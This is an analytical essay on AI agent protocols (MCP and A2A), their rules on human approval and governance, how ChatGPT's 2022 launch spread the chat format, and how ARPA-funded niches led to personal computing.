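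Developers were also downloading MCP's software kits over 400 million times a month by July 2026, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A2A's adoption is usually measured by the number of organisations that support it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reported more than 150 in April, and the project was still using the same figure in August.

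These numbers come from the protocols' promoters, who have reasons to advertise popularity, as Shapiro and Varian describe. A company can join a foundation without building anything, and automated systems may download the same software many times a day. Competitors' behaviour is better evidence. OpenAI and Google could have promoted their own ways of connecting models to tools, but they support one that Anthropic invented. Anthropic and Google each gave up control of a protocol, which makes sense if each expects to earn more from a small share of a large market for agents than from a larger share of a smaller one.

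### The July 2026 revision

Once many people have built on a standard, they may resist changes that would break their work. MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 tested this, because it changed how all clients and servers communicate.

The original design suited one program talking to one server on the same computer. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that the two sides began with a handshake and kept a record of the session until it ended. This caused problems for large services, which spread requests among many copies of a server. If one copy performed the handshake and another received the next request, the second might not recognise the session. Operators had to send each client back to the same copy or make all the copies share their records. The new version removes the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the information a server needs, so any copy can answer it.

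Developers had to do substantial work to keep up with the revision. Real Python (2026) called the month the most disruptive since MCP's launch, partly because a new version of the Python kit renamed the component that most Python servers are built on. The Agentic AI Foundation expected simple lookup servers to need only modest updates, and servers that relied on sessions or long-running work to need a broader review. The security company Akamai found that the revision removed several old weaknesses, including session hijacking, but created new opportunities for abuse if developers didn't secure the features that replaced sessions.

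The maintainers also tried to ease the change by updating the kits for four programming languages on release day and promising that several outdated features would keep working for at least twelve months. A2A had already gone through a similar break. Version 1.0 changed its message format, but an agent's card can offer both the old and new versions so that older clients can still connect. Even so, Ghumare notes that the JavaScript kit for A2A 1.0 arrived four months after the specification.

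Wide adoption therefore hasn't made the details of either protocol rigid. Programmers can rewrite software much faster than a generation of typists could retrain, and AI coding tools can do part of the rewriting. But the July revision is weak evidence that outsiders could redirect MCP, because MCP's own maintainers designed it and the large companies that run servers wanted it. The revision also changed only how messages travel, not their purpose. It is too early to know how smoothly everyone will migrate, since developers can put off part of the work until at least July 2027.

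### What remains contested

Agents need more than ways to connect to tools and delegate to other agents. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) surveyed their other needs in October, when four still had rival proposals, and quoted an analyst who called the situation a "land grab".

| Part | Main proposals and their backers | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Agentic Resource Discovery (Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face); AGNTCY (originally Cisco, now a Linux Foundation project); MCP's planned server cards | Which services agents can find easily |
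| Identity | AGNTCY's signed badges; AAuth (Dick Hardt); MCP's plans to extend existing login standards | Whose authority an agent has, and who can withdraw it |
| Payment | Agent Payments Protocol (Google Cloud and PayPal); Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | How a shop knows that a buyer approved a purchase |
| Transport | The web's existing protocol, HTTP; Agent Transport Protocol (no large backer in Branscombe's survey) | How agents' messages travel across the internet |

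Transport is the least likely to change, because the web runs on HTTP and both MCP and A2A already use it. Payment looks most like an old-fashioned standards battle, with an AI company and a payments company on each side. It may not need a single winner, though, because shops that accept several kinds of bank card could also accept several kinds of agent payment.

Whoever controls how agents are found gains power. A2A specifies where to find an agent's card if you know the agent's web address, but there is no standard directory for finding agents you haven't heard of. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how people find services can influence which ones they find. A company that ran the most popular directory could favour its own partners even if all the underlying protocols were open.

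Small contributors can still shape how agents prove their identity. Hardt, one of the people behind the login standard OAuth, published IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) as an Internet-Draft, a working document that has no official standing and expires after six months. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes another scheme, in which agents carry signed proof of their qualifications. The rival designs may meet different needs. A credential can prove which company published an agent, for example, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust that company and what the agent may do.

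The connection between models and tools is the most settled of these parts, because the leading AI companies support MCP and developers use it heavily. A2A also has no comparable rival left, but there is less evidence of its use. The best example is in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), which reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside other apps. Both agreements cover how systems communicate and leave open how much people should delegate to them.

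### What the rules require about consent

In technical specifications, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason. Under MCP's rules, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), contained the same clause, and the July 2026 revision kept it. But the specification doesn't prescribe how people interact with tools, so a product that never asks for approval can still comply. By contrast, servers must check the inputs they receive and limit how often a client can call a tool.

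MCP also lets the maker of a tool attach hints, for instance that the tool only reads data or might destroy some. If an agent tries to delete old files, a client can use the hint to show the user a list first. A tool without hints counts as potentially destructive by default. These hints are useful only if the client trusts the server, because a dishonest server can label a deletion tool as read-only. According to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, which restricts what the agent's software can reach. Businesses that use MCP want more hints. An interest group with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic is working on the subject, including the open question of how hints should relate to human approval.

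A2A handles approval by pausing the task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs approval to restart a company's payment service. The request can pass up a chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. The agent must not treat the pause as permission or assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task. But A2A doesn't define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If the payment service fails again an hour later, the companies that built the system determine whether the agent may restart it.

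AGNTCY proposes to fill this gap with a permission limited to one task, one action and a short period. The person approving it would see both the original goal and the specific action, which might make them less likely to approve by reflex. But A2A has no field for naming the operation that a request invokes, so a control system can't easily compare the request with a list of permitted actions. AGNTCY suggests an extension to add this field, but nobody has registered the extension, and the proposed permission doesn't exist yet.

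Aembit, a security company, reports that AAuth lets a service request human approval and withhold an agent's credentials until it is given. This makes approval harder to skip than a prompt in the client, which a developer could remove by redesigning the client. The safeguard still depends on the person reading the request. Anthropic found that users approve nearly all permission prompts, which suggests that many wouldn't read it, and a rule making every prompt compulsory could lead more people to approve without reading.

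MCP's planned changes point towards less direct supervision. Its current login process assumes that a person approves access in a browser. The August 2026 roadmap on the Model Context Protocol blog includes support for agents that act for a user who isn't present or pass narrower authority to other agents. This could make delegation safer, because many agents now rely on long-lived credentials that give them more access than they need, but it would also remove one of the steps that require a person to be present.

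### Who can change the rules

Anyone can propose a change to MCP. Working groups sort the proposals in their own areas, and core maintainers set the project's direction. Proposals that fit the roadmap get faster review and have the best chance of acceptance, because maintainers have little time. The August roadmap has five priorities: messaging for long-running agents, transport, agent identity, improvements to tools, and better software development kits. None is mainly about how people supervise agents, although the work on identity affects supervision.

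A small organisation can therefore take part, but large companies have an advantage because they can pay staff to attend the groups and can test proposals on their own products. GitHub and OpenAI, for example, proposed new hints about trust and sensitive data after finding gaps while running MCP themselves. An outsider with a working prototype can start with an extension. MCP's working groups can experiment with extensions before making a formal proposal, and A2A lets any agent declare one by web address. But an extension has little effect unless the makers of popular clients support it.

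### Cheaper to switch vendors, cheaper to delegate

Shared protocols weaken vendor lock-in. If six AI products each need a custom connection to 50 services, developers must build 300 connections. With a shared protocol, they build one interface for each product and each service, or 56 in all. A seventh product then needs one interface instead of 50 connections, so a start-up can compete without first persuading every service to support it. Customers who change vendors can also keep most of their connectors, though stored memory, staff habits and control of discovery can still tie them to a vendor.

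The same saving can strengthen the agent paradigm even though other designs benefit too. Suppose a developer can build either an agent or an argument-mapping tool, and each needs connections that cost $50,000 (all figures here are invented). The agent's interface is a text box that costs $10,000, while the mapping tool needs a special interface that costs $60,000. The totals are $60,000 for the agent and $110,000 for the tool, so the tool costs nearly twice as much. If a shared protocol cuts the cost of connections to $5,000, the totals fall to $15,000 and $65,000. The developer would save $45,000 on either product, but the tool would now cost more than four times as much as the agent.

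That comparison won't hold for every product. An agent that spends money or changes records needs testing and safeguards that a mapping tool doesn't, and those could cost more than an interface. MCP is also helping with interfaces through an extension called MCP Apps, which lets a service display interactive controls inside a conversation so that a user can adjust a design by hand instead of asking the model to do it. Alternatives would benefit more if developers could reuse such controls across many products.

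The people who promote the protocols mostly expect delegation to spread, and their forecasts may help bring that about, as forecasts can in any standards battle. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* says that an AI system without tools lists steps while "you become its hands", and presents MCP as the solution. To an advocate of assistants, a person who carries out the steps may be learning from them or catching mistakes.

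MCP and A2A therefore affect the choice of paradigm differently. An ambient editor that checks a lawyer's draft can search the firm's old contracts through the same MCP connectors that an agent would use. It gains much less from A2A, because it leaves the next step to the lawyer and so rarely has a task to delegate.

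## How far ChatGPT's launch fixed the chat format by chance

Most of the products that use these protocols began as chat windows or run inside one. The chat format spread after ChatGPT's launch, which OpenAI prepared in about two weeks and expected few people to notice. If a small decision at that point fixed the format, the launch would be good evidence for the fourth premise of the argument for early steering, that small actors can do enough to change which paradigm wins.

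### From WebGPT to a two-week sprint

ChatGPT's conversational interface came from WebGPT, a December 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). WebGPT used tools, as agents do now. John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that people who get an answer want to ask follow-up questions, and that the system sometimes needs to ask what they meant. His team therefore made the next version conversational and built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022. The team later gave web browsing less weight because the model could already answer so many questions without it.

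In 2022, OpenAI put more effort into models that follow a single written instruction than into chat. When it trained GPT-4 to follow instructions in the second half of the year, the results were so good that people "forgot about chat for a little while", as Schulman put it.

OpenAI also tried narrower products. Greg Brockman, its president, told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that early testers didn't know what to talk to the chatbot about. The company then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data to train them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalls a different problem in Rachitsky's *Nick Turley*, an August 2025 podcast interview. He says that people who tested tools such as a meeting bot and a coding tool kept wanting to use them for something else. According to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI shelved the general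 chatbot in the autumn of 2022 and returned to it in November, after the specialised products had failed to catch on among staff.

The team had given its prototype to about 50 friends and relatives. Roughly 10% of them, or about five people, used it every day, and two of those talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. This uneven use may explain why Brockman remembered a cool reception, while Schulman said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that testers had liked it.

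In mid-November, executives ordered a public release within two weeks. Roose (2023) reports in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that some of them feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and that they hoped to get feedback for GPT-4 by releasing an older model. The decision was still in doubt the night before the launch. A colleague recalled on an OpenAI podcast (2025) that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had asked the chatbot ten hard questions and accepted perhaps five of the answers.

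Most staff who answered an internal poll expected between 10,000 and 50,000 users. According to another account, quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess in a betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

The staff's surprise doesn't show that the result depended on chance, because they may have misjudged a demand that almost any good, free chatbot would have met. People are also more likely to tell stories about how a product almost didn't launch if it later succeeded.

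### Changing one decision at a time

One way to test whether an outcome depended on chance is to ask whether it would have been different if only one small decision had changed. The answer is always a judgement. The best evidence is what companies were doing before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, because it influenced almost everything they released afterwards.

| Feature of the outcome | Small change | Probable result |
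|---|---|---|
| Date | OpenAI's executives keep to their original plan | A launch in early 2023 |
| Firm | Anthropic releases its chatbot in the summer of 2022 | Anthropic might have had the first big success |
| Chat box | OpenAI releases its coding tool first | Chat arrives within months but might dominate less |
| General-purpose scope | Schulman loses the argument over narrower tools | General products probably follow, perhaps after a longer delay |
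| Assistant character | OpenAI gives its human raters different criteria | A helpful assistant with different manners |

Chance affected the launch date most, but moved it by only a few months. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. If ChatGPT had given a worse answer to one of Sutskever's questions, OpenAI might have gone back to that plan.

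It is harder to judge how far chance decided which firm made chat popular. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* explains that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that an early release could have pushed other companies into a race, according to NDTV. If Anthropic had released Claude then, it would have reached the public before ChatGPT. But an early release did not guarantee success. In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot on a public web page. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as able to search the internet and remember past conversations, but Roose reports that it flopped. Character.AI, a start-up founded by two former Google engineers, opened its chatbots to everyone in September. Tiku (2022), in *‘Chat’ with Musk,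 Trump or Xi*, reports that they logged hundreds of thousands of interactions in three weeks. That was a respectable response, but far short of ChatGPT's.

These rivals are also the main evidence that the chat box would have come without ChatGPT. Google had a chatbot too. Business Insider reported that an engineer there began working on it around 2018 and that executives blocked its release over safety concerns. By August 2022, Google was letting people register their interest in trying its successor, LaMDA. Five companies, including OpenAI, had therefore built chatbots before ChatGPT's launch.

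Training methods also favoured conversation. OpenAI paid people to write and compare responses, and Schulman found that "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" was a confusing task for them. They had a much clearer idea of how a helpful robot should behave in a conversation, so the chat models were more consistent and easier to use. Other companies would have had the same reason to train their models on dialogue without ChatGPT's example.

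It is less certain that chat would have become so dominant. OpenAI's staff saw chatbots as a backwater with no successful precedents, and Meta's failures supported that view. Weise, Metz and colleagues (2023) found in *Big Tech Muscles In* that large companies had held back for fear of rogue chatbots and legal trouble, and that these worries mattered much less once ChatGPT was out. If the first big success had been a coding tool, the same companies might have rushed to copy that, and chat might have been one popular format among several.

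Whether ChatGPT's general-purpose scope was a matter of chance depends largely on why the narrower tools failed, which Turley and Brockman explain differently. If testers kept pushing specialised products towards general use, as Turley says, some company would soon have offered a general one, whatever OpenAI decided. If the specialised tools failed for lack of data, as Brockman says, a company with better data could have made them work, and Schulman's argument for keeping the product broad may have mattered a great deal. Turley and Brockman were both recalling events after the general product had succeeded. Turley's explanation seems somewhat more likely, because the underlying models could already write, translate and program, and a company had to do extra work to confine them to one task.

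In 2022, chatbots that played characters were serious competitors to the assistant. Character.AI let people talk to imitations of Albert Einstein and Sherlock Holmes, and Schulman recalls that Google's published examples also showed its chatbots adopting personas, mostly for fun. These personas weren't much help to someone who wanted to rewrite a program. OpenAI had been training models to follow instructions since before ChatGPT, and Anthropic was training its own to be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant would therefore probably have appeared without ChatGPT's November launch.

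ChatGPT's way of replying owed more to accident than its chat format did. Early ChatGPT often began a reply with "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Jan Leike, who worked on it, told Heaven that nobody had explicitly put the phrase in. Raters ranked such replies highly, and the model learned to produce them. A model's trained character is part of the core of an AI product, where changes are risky, so small choices about how to instruct raters may last longer than choices about the chat box.

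### What other companies copied

Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's launch and released its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft built a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Baidu prepared one in China. By ChatGPT's third anniversary, chatbots had become the main way people used language models, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*.

Turley told Rachitsky that chat had been "the simplest way to ship at the time". He was baffled by its success, and more baffled that so many companies had copied it instead of trying something else. Many also copied ChatGPT's price of $20 a month. OpenAI had introduced the subscription to deter less serious users, because the service kept failing under heavy demand. Turley settled on the price after sending four questions to users on the chat platform Discord and considering a slightly higher figure.

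This differed from the increasing returns in Arthur's model, because sharing OpenAI's format didn't make Google's chatbot more useful. Google copied a format that had just proved popular, which was safer than testing an unknown one. Such imitation can spread a design very quickly, but the design may not last, because companies have the same reason to copy any later design that visibly succeeds.

The launch also left a lot undecided. The first ChatGPT couldn't browse the web or save past conversations. GitHub Copilot, already on sale, used a language model without a chatbot, suggesting code inside a programmer's editor. Most importantly, the launch didn't settle who chooses the steps of a task. ChatGPT began as an assistant partly because its model wasn't reliable enough to be much else, and companies later put agents behind the same chat box.

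### The prediction that ChatGPT would stop looking like a chatbot

In late 2024, Turley told The Verge that he would be very surprised if ChatGPT still looked like a chatbot a year later. He expected its chat-based interactions to seem as dated as the instant messaging of the 1990s.

The prediction was wrong about appearance, since the chatbot was still the standard form in November 2025. That August, Turley himself still compared ChatGPT to MS-DOS, the text-based system that most personal computers used before Windows, and said OpenAI hadn't built its Windows yet. He expected people to keep using ordinary language but found turn-by-turn chat "really limiting", and suggested that an AI system could create a suitable interface for each task.

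The work ChatGPT did behind the chat box had changed more. By August 2025 it had an agent mode, in which users could watch the system work and had to confirm some of its actions. In December OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as suited to "long-running agents". In 2026 the company added dots, which can start tasks unprompted. Turley had also predicted in 2024 that agents would arrive gradually as features of ChatGPT, and that forecast has held up better. People still type into a chat box, but they increasingly use it to assign tasks.

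Turley gave two reasons that may explain why the format lasted longer than he expected. The first is that its popularity absorbed the company's attention. "We've gotten pretty sidetracked by just making the chatbot great," he told The Verge, adding that OpenAI had meant to build something more useful. The second is that delegating to an AI system doesn't come naturally to most people, who must first work out what they want. The first is a form of reinforcement, since early success drew further investment into the same design. It delayed a change that the head of the product wanted, but it didn't keep agents out.

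### What a small actor could have done in 2022

The two-week sprint was a small effort only by OpenAI's standards. Kahn saw documents projecting that the company would spend about $545 million in 2022, or $21 million every two weeks, and bring in less than $30 million. Microsoft had already invested $3 billion. Once ChatGPT was popular, Roose estimated that the free service cost millions of dollars a week to run. A foundation or research group could have afforded a similar experiment, but not the years of model-building before it or the cost of running the service afterward.

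The best counterargument is that outsiders could have built the interface. GPT-3.5 had been available to software developers for at least six months, and Turley thinks anyone could have used it to build something like ChatGPT, perhaps of lower quality, and that it would have taken off. Schulman, more cautiously, thinks outsiders could have come fairly close if OpenAI had let them train GPT-3.5 further, but only after several rounds of correcting its answers. A start-up would still have had to pay OpenAI for every reply, and Turley believes that making ChatGPT free was a large part of its success. So a small developer might have revealed the demand for chat and prompted bigger companies to copy the idea, even if it couldn't serve that demand itself. That could be enough for someone who cares about which paradigm spreads and not about who profits.

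Holding back was much less effective. Anthropic, a young company in 2022, kept Claude private to try to avoid starting a race, and Google also kept its chatbots from the public. Their caution may have delayed the boom by some months, but it couldn't prevent OpenAI from starting one. Preventing a rush to release chatbots required all of these companies to wait, since any one of them could set it off. A small actor is therefore better placed to spread a new way of working than to stop others from spreading theirs.

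ChatGPT is also a misleading guide to the odds of success, because people study it for having succeeded. Meta had plenty of money too, but its science chatbot Galactica was public for only three days that same November. OpenAI also did not release ChatGPT to make chat the standard. Turley says the team planned to collect data over the holidays and then wind the service down. The launch shows that a modest decision inside a rich laboratory can have enormous effects, but a campaign to steer AI also has to predict those effects, and the people closest to this decision could not.

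## Protected niches and the ARPA programme behind personal computing

People can protect a promising design without knowing whether it will succeed. Innovation researchers use the term "niche" for a setting that shields a new technology from normal market competition while it improves. For example, from 1962 the US defence agency ARPA paid researchers who wanted computers to support human thinking, and many of their ideas reached the public in Apple's Macintosh in 1984. If a small ARPA office caused this, small actors may have more power over technology than ChatGPT's launch would lead us to think.

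### How a niche is supposed to work

New technologies are usually crude and expensive at first, and few people would buy them. In *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* (1998), Kemp, Schot and Hoogma proposed deliberately creating niches where real users would try a technology under temporary protection, such as a subsidy. The technology's backers would then remove the protection in stages. They meant this approach, known as strategic niche management, for cleaner transport and farming, but it could apply to any technology someone considers worth developing.

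A protected niche's success depends on shaping expectations, building networks and learning. Schot and Geels, in *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys*, explain that expectations help most when they are specific, shared by many participants and supported by results. Suppose a foundation pays ten town councils to use an argument-mapping tool in planning disputes. An expectation of "fewer new objections at the final hearing" would guide the councils better than "better debate", because they could check whether it was met.

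The network should be broad, with residents, property developers and perhaps a sceptic as well as planners and programmers. It should also be deep, meaning that participants can commit their organisations' money and staff.

Learning also has two forms. First-order learning means collecting facts about the tool, such as how often it crashes. Second-order learning means questioning the assumptions behind it. For example, the councils might discover that residents can follow the arguments and are angry because nobody answers them.

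Schot and Geels reviewed ten years of case studies, most of them European. Where niches failed, the projects had often involved few outsiders and produced little second-order learning, or involved too few established organisations to obtain resources. But researchers had used the approach only to judge projects afterwards, so the studies show a correlation and don't show that following the advice would help a project.

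The theory's founders were cautious about what any single project could achieve. Schot, Kemp and colleagues (1999), in *Strategic Niche Management as a Tool for Transition*, studied 12 transport experiments for the European Union. They concluded that the link from experiments to wider change was too indirect and uncertain for any theory to predict which experiments would succeed. Three years later, Hoogma and colleagues admitted they had been "certainly over-optimistic". The feedback that was supposed to carry a technology out of its niche was much weaker than they had expected, and seemed to take five years or more.

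### Niche, regime and landscape

A technology developed in a well-run niche still has to compete with the regime, meaning the established technology and the skills, rules, suppliers and habits that hold it in place. Frank Geels developed the standard account of this competition, the multi-level perspective, in *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes* (2002). It adds a third level, the landscape, which covers wars, recessions and slow social trends that people in the niche and the regime don't control. A new technology spreads when it has gained strength in its niche and outside pressure has weakened the regime.

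Geels's example was the change from sailing ships to steamships between 1780 and 1900. Steam moved through a series of niches, such as river transport and subsidised mail, and also benefited from growth in the whole shipping market. Shipbuilders at first added steam engines to sailing ships, which shows that a niche technology can begin as an addition to its rival.

German electricity illustrates all three levels. According to Wesche and Hendriks (2026), in *Understanding Sustainability Transitions*, a 1990 law obliged utilities to buy renewable power at 90% of the retail price. It passed while the government was preoccupied with reunification, and few people expected much from it. In 1994 the environment minister, Angela Merkel, thought renewables were unlikely ever to supply more than 4% of the country's electricity, but by 2022 they supplied 44.6%. The law protected the niche, while the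 nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima and a change of government in 1998 weakened the regime.

In 2012, Adrian Smith and Rob Raven distinguished two kinds of niche technology. Some "fit and conform", competing under the existing rules. Others "stretch and transform", and their supporters must change the rules before the technology can spread. Software that points out contradictions in a contract fits a law firm's existing routine. A tool that makes lawyers map every argument before drafting might require the firm to change how it trains staff and bills clients.

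The first kind generally spreads faster. Wesche and Hendriks report that solar panels and electric cars have grown quickly because they replace one part of a system, while car sharing and whole-house renovation have stayed small. This is a problem for anyone who wants to change how people work with AI, because the tools that spread most easily may be the ones that change it least.

### Three objections

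Historical studies of technological transitions tend to start with a transition that happened and look back for the niche it came from. As with ChatGPT's launch, studying mainly successes makes niches seem more powerful than they are. This objection applies fully to the ARPA programme but less to the transport experiments, many of which achieved little.

The three levels are also vague. In *The multi-level perspective on sustainability transitions*, Geels responds to seven criticisms, including that regimes are hard to identify in practice and that "landscape" is used for whatever is left over. If any helpful outside event can count as landscape pressure, the theory can explain every success after the fact. Researchers can test it only if they say beforehand which pressures they expect to matter.

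The remaining problem is protection that never ends. Schot and Geels warn that too much protection can produce expensive failures that nobody wants. Anique Hommels and others have argued that new technologies do better when their makers expose them to risk and opposition early. Schot and Geels reply that controlled exposure was always part of the approach, but agree that researchers should pay more attention to how protection ends. Incentives make it hard to end, because the people who know most about a niche technology often depend on its funding.

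### Licklider's office

In 1960, most computer users gave their problems to specialists and waited. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, illustrated the trouble with the example of a commander who tries to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. A week later, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The commander gets 20 feet of paper covered with numbers, which only suggest another tactic to test.

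In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a much closer partnership between people and computers. In 1957 he had tracked his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this routine work while people set the goals, asked the questions and judged the results. Such a computer would be closer to an assistant than to an agent. Licklider distinguished this arrangement from automated systems whose human operators did only the jobs engineers had failed to automate.

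He expected the partnership to be temporary, conceding that machines would eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines wouldn't do much militarily important thinking alone before 1980. That left about 5 years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

ARPA, founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, gave Licklider the chance to act on these ideas. He took charge of its computing work on 1 October 1962, with an initial budget of $10 million a year, according to History of Information's *Licklider at the Information Processing Techniques Office, Begins Funding Research*. Van Atta explains in a history of the agency that the office was meant to explore techniques that might help with military command and control. Licklider interpreted this mandate broadly.

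The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts the office's budget at $15 million in 1965, or roughly $150 million in today's money. That was far more than other agencies spent on computing research, but tiny beside the cost of the Pentagon's SAGE air-defence system, estimated at $8 billion to $12 billion.

Its largest early project was Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. The project developed time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. Licklider considered this essential because computers were too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. MIT's first system eventually had 160 terminals, 30 of which could be used at once. When IBM wouldn't modify its machines for the next system, MIT turned to General Electric. By 1967, 20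 firms were competing in a $20 million market for time-sharing services, and by the mid-1970s almost every new mainframe supported time-sharing.

The office's managers had unusual freedom. A project needed only two approvals above the programme manager, and grants often ran for several years. Licklider chose his successor, Ivan Sutherland, and later directors kept much the same vision. The office held annual meetings where researchers compared results, and separate ones for graduate students. Researchers who study protected niches consider such exchanges important because lessons from isolated projects otherwise disappear.

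ARPA did very well on two of the theory's three processes, expectations and learning. Licklider's vision was specific enough to guide engineers, and the researchers tested their systems by using them every day. Its network, the third process, was deep but narrow, since most of the money went to computer experts at a few institutions. Nobody had to make the tools suitable for an office worker who had only an hour for training.

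### Engelbart's system and its route to the Macintosh

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had a similar aim but struggled to find support. In a 1962 letter to the science administrator Vannevar Bush, published in *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, he wrote that for years he had met "almost nothing but negative reactions". The Air Force then agreed to pay for half his time while he worked out his ideas.

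The result was Engelbart (1962), *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report on how to help people understand and solve complex problems. Engelbart argued that a person's abilities depend on their tools, language, methods and training, which have to develop together. For example, someone who had to write with a pencil tied to a brick would write less and would probably organise their thoughts differently. A better writing tool could also change how people think, but only if they learned new methods to go with it.

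ARPA and the space agency NASA then funded a laboratory where Engelbart could build such a system. He and his colleague Bill English made the first mouse in 1964. On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated the system at a conference in San Francisco. In 90 minutes he used the mouse to edit text, followed links between documents, and worked on a shared document with a colleague about 30 miles away, whose face appeared on the screen.

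ARPA became less generous in the 1970s, as Congress and the Pentagon demanded research with clearer military uses. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes how the agency's director ended the computing office's autonomy and, after Licklider's second term running it, picked a colonel to succeed him instead of letting him choose. This wasn't the planned removal of protection that Kemp and colleagues recommend. The work survived partly because Xerox, rich from selling photocopiers, had opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970.

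PARC gave many of the same people a second niche. Robert Taylor, who had run ARPA's computing office in the late 1960s, helped recruit and lead its computer scientists. English and several others came from Engelbart's laboratory, and Alan Kay, Butler Lampson and Charles Thacker had all worked on ARPA projects at universities. In 1973 they completed the Alto, a computer for one person with a mouse and a screen that could show pages as they would look in print. Each cost more than $10,000 to build. Xerox made about 2,000, mostly for its own staff, universities and government offices.

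The commercial version, the Xerox Star, went on sale in 1981 at $16,595 per workstation. Customers also needed a network and shared equipment, so few bought it. Apple's engineers, some of whom had come from PARC, put many of the same ideas into the Macintosh. It went on sale for $2,495 in January 1984, more than 21 years after Licklider joined ARPA.

Myers's *Brief History of HCI* quotes the researcher Stuart Card, who said that government money paid for developing the ideas and training the teams, and that corporate laboratories then helped turn the technology into commercial products. Neither kind of niche produced a mass-market computer by itself.

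### What survived and what fell away

The mouse, windows, linked text and direct interaction with a computer all survived. People could learn each of them quickly, and each was useful without the rest of Engelbart's system. Companies could therefore add them to ordinary computers one at a time. Linked text took longest to reach the public. It arrived with the World Wide Web in the 1990s, in a simpler form than Engelbart had built.

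The chorded keyboard, or keyset, fell out of use. Users pressed its five keys singly or together, like chords on a piano, which gave 31 combinations (2⁵ − 1), enough for the alphabet. An expert could type short commands with the left hand while the right stayed on the mouse. The annotated article *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* notes that the keyset never became as popular as the mouse.

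A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the keyset takes 30 hours to learn and saves one second each time it spares the user from moving a hand between the mouse and the keyboard. Somebody who avoids 300 of these movements a day saves five minutes a day and recovers the learning time in 360 working days. Somebody who avoids 30 a day needs 3,600 working days, or about 14 years. Learning the keyset therefore made sense for full-time experts in a laboratory, but not for most people who bought a Macintosh.

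Long training disappeared for a similar reason. Engelbart expected people to put serious effort into learning a powerful system, as they do with a musical instrument. The makers of personal computers wanted customers to get results on the first day. They adopted his tools but left out most of the methods and training he thought the tools required.

Working together on shared documents was set aside for a different reason. Engelbart's users shared a central computer, which made it fairly easy to show two of them the same text. The first personal computers kept each user's files on a separate machine, often without a network, so the cheap chips that made computers affordable also made this kind of work harder. The idea was postponed rather than rejected, and it became common only after web-based editors arrived in the 2000s.

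This pattern fits Smith and Raven's distinction. The parts of Engelbart's work that fitted existing offices and habits spread, while those that required people to change how they worked disappeared or were not adopted for decades. Engelbart succeeded if his goal was to put better tools on people's desks, but much less clearly if it was to make groups better at solving complex problems.

### What the funding changed

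ARPA's money could have changed when interactive computing arrived, what it was like, or only where people developed it. The evidence is strongest that it changed where. ARPA concentrated these grants on a few centres, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and their graduates took the work into American companies. But someone who wants to steer a technology cares more about when it arrives and what it is like.

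ARPA's funding probably brought interactive computing forward by some years. Three organisations had developed time-sharing systems before ARPA funded Project MAC, including MIT, which had a grant from the National Science Foundation. ARPA paid for much larger systems and helped persuade manufacturers to take time-sharing seriously. The National Academies similarly conclude that federal funding hastened the commercialisation of technology that industry laboratories had developed.

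ARPA's effect on the content of personal computing is harder to establish. Engelbart's years of rejection suggest that his full system would not have found a commercial sponsor, but some parts of it would have appeared anyway. SAGE's operators already pointed at their screens with light pens, and Germany's Telefunken independently began selling a mouse with a rolling ball in 1968, shortly before Engelbart's demonstration. ARPA's most distinctive contribution was probably to combine such devices into a style of working and to train people who believed in it.

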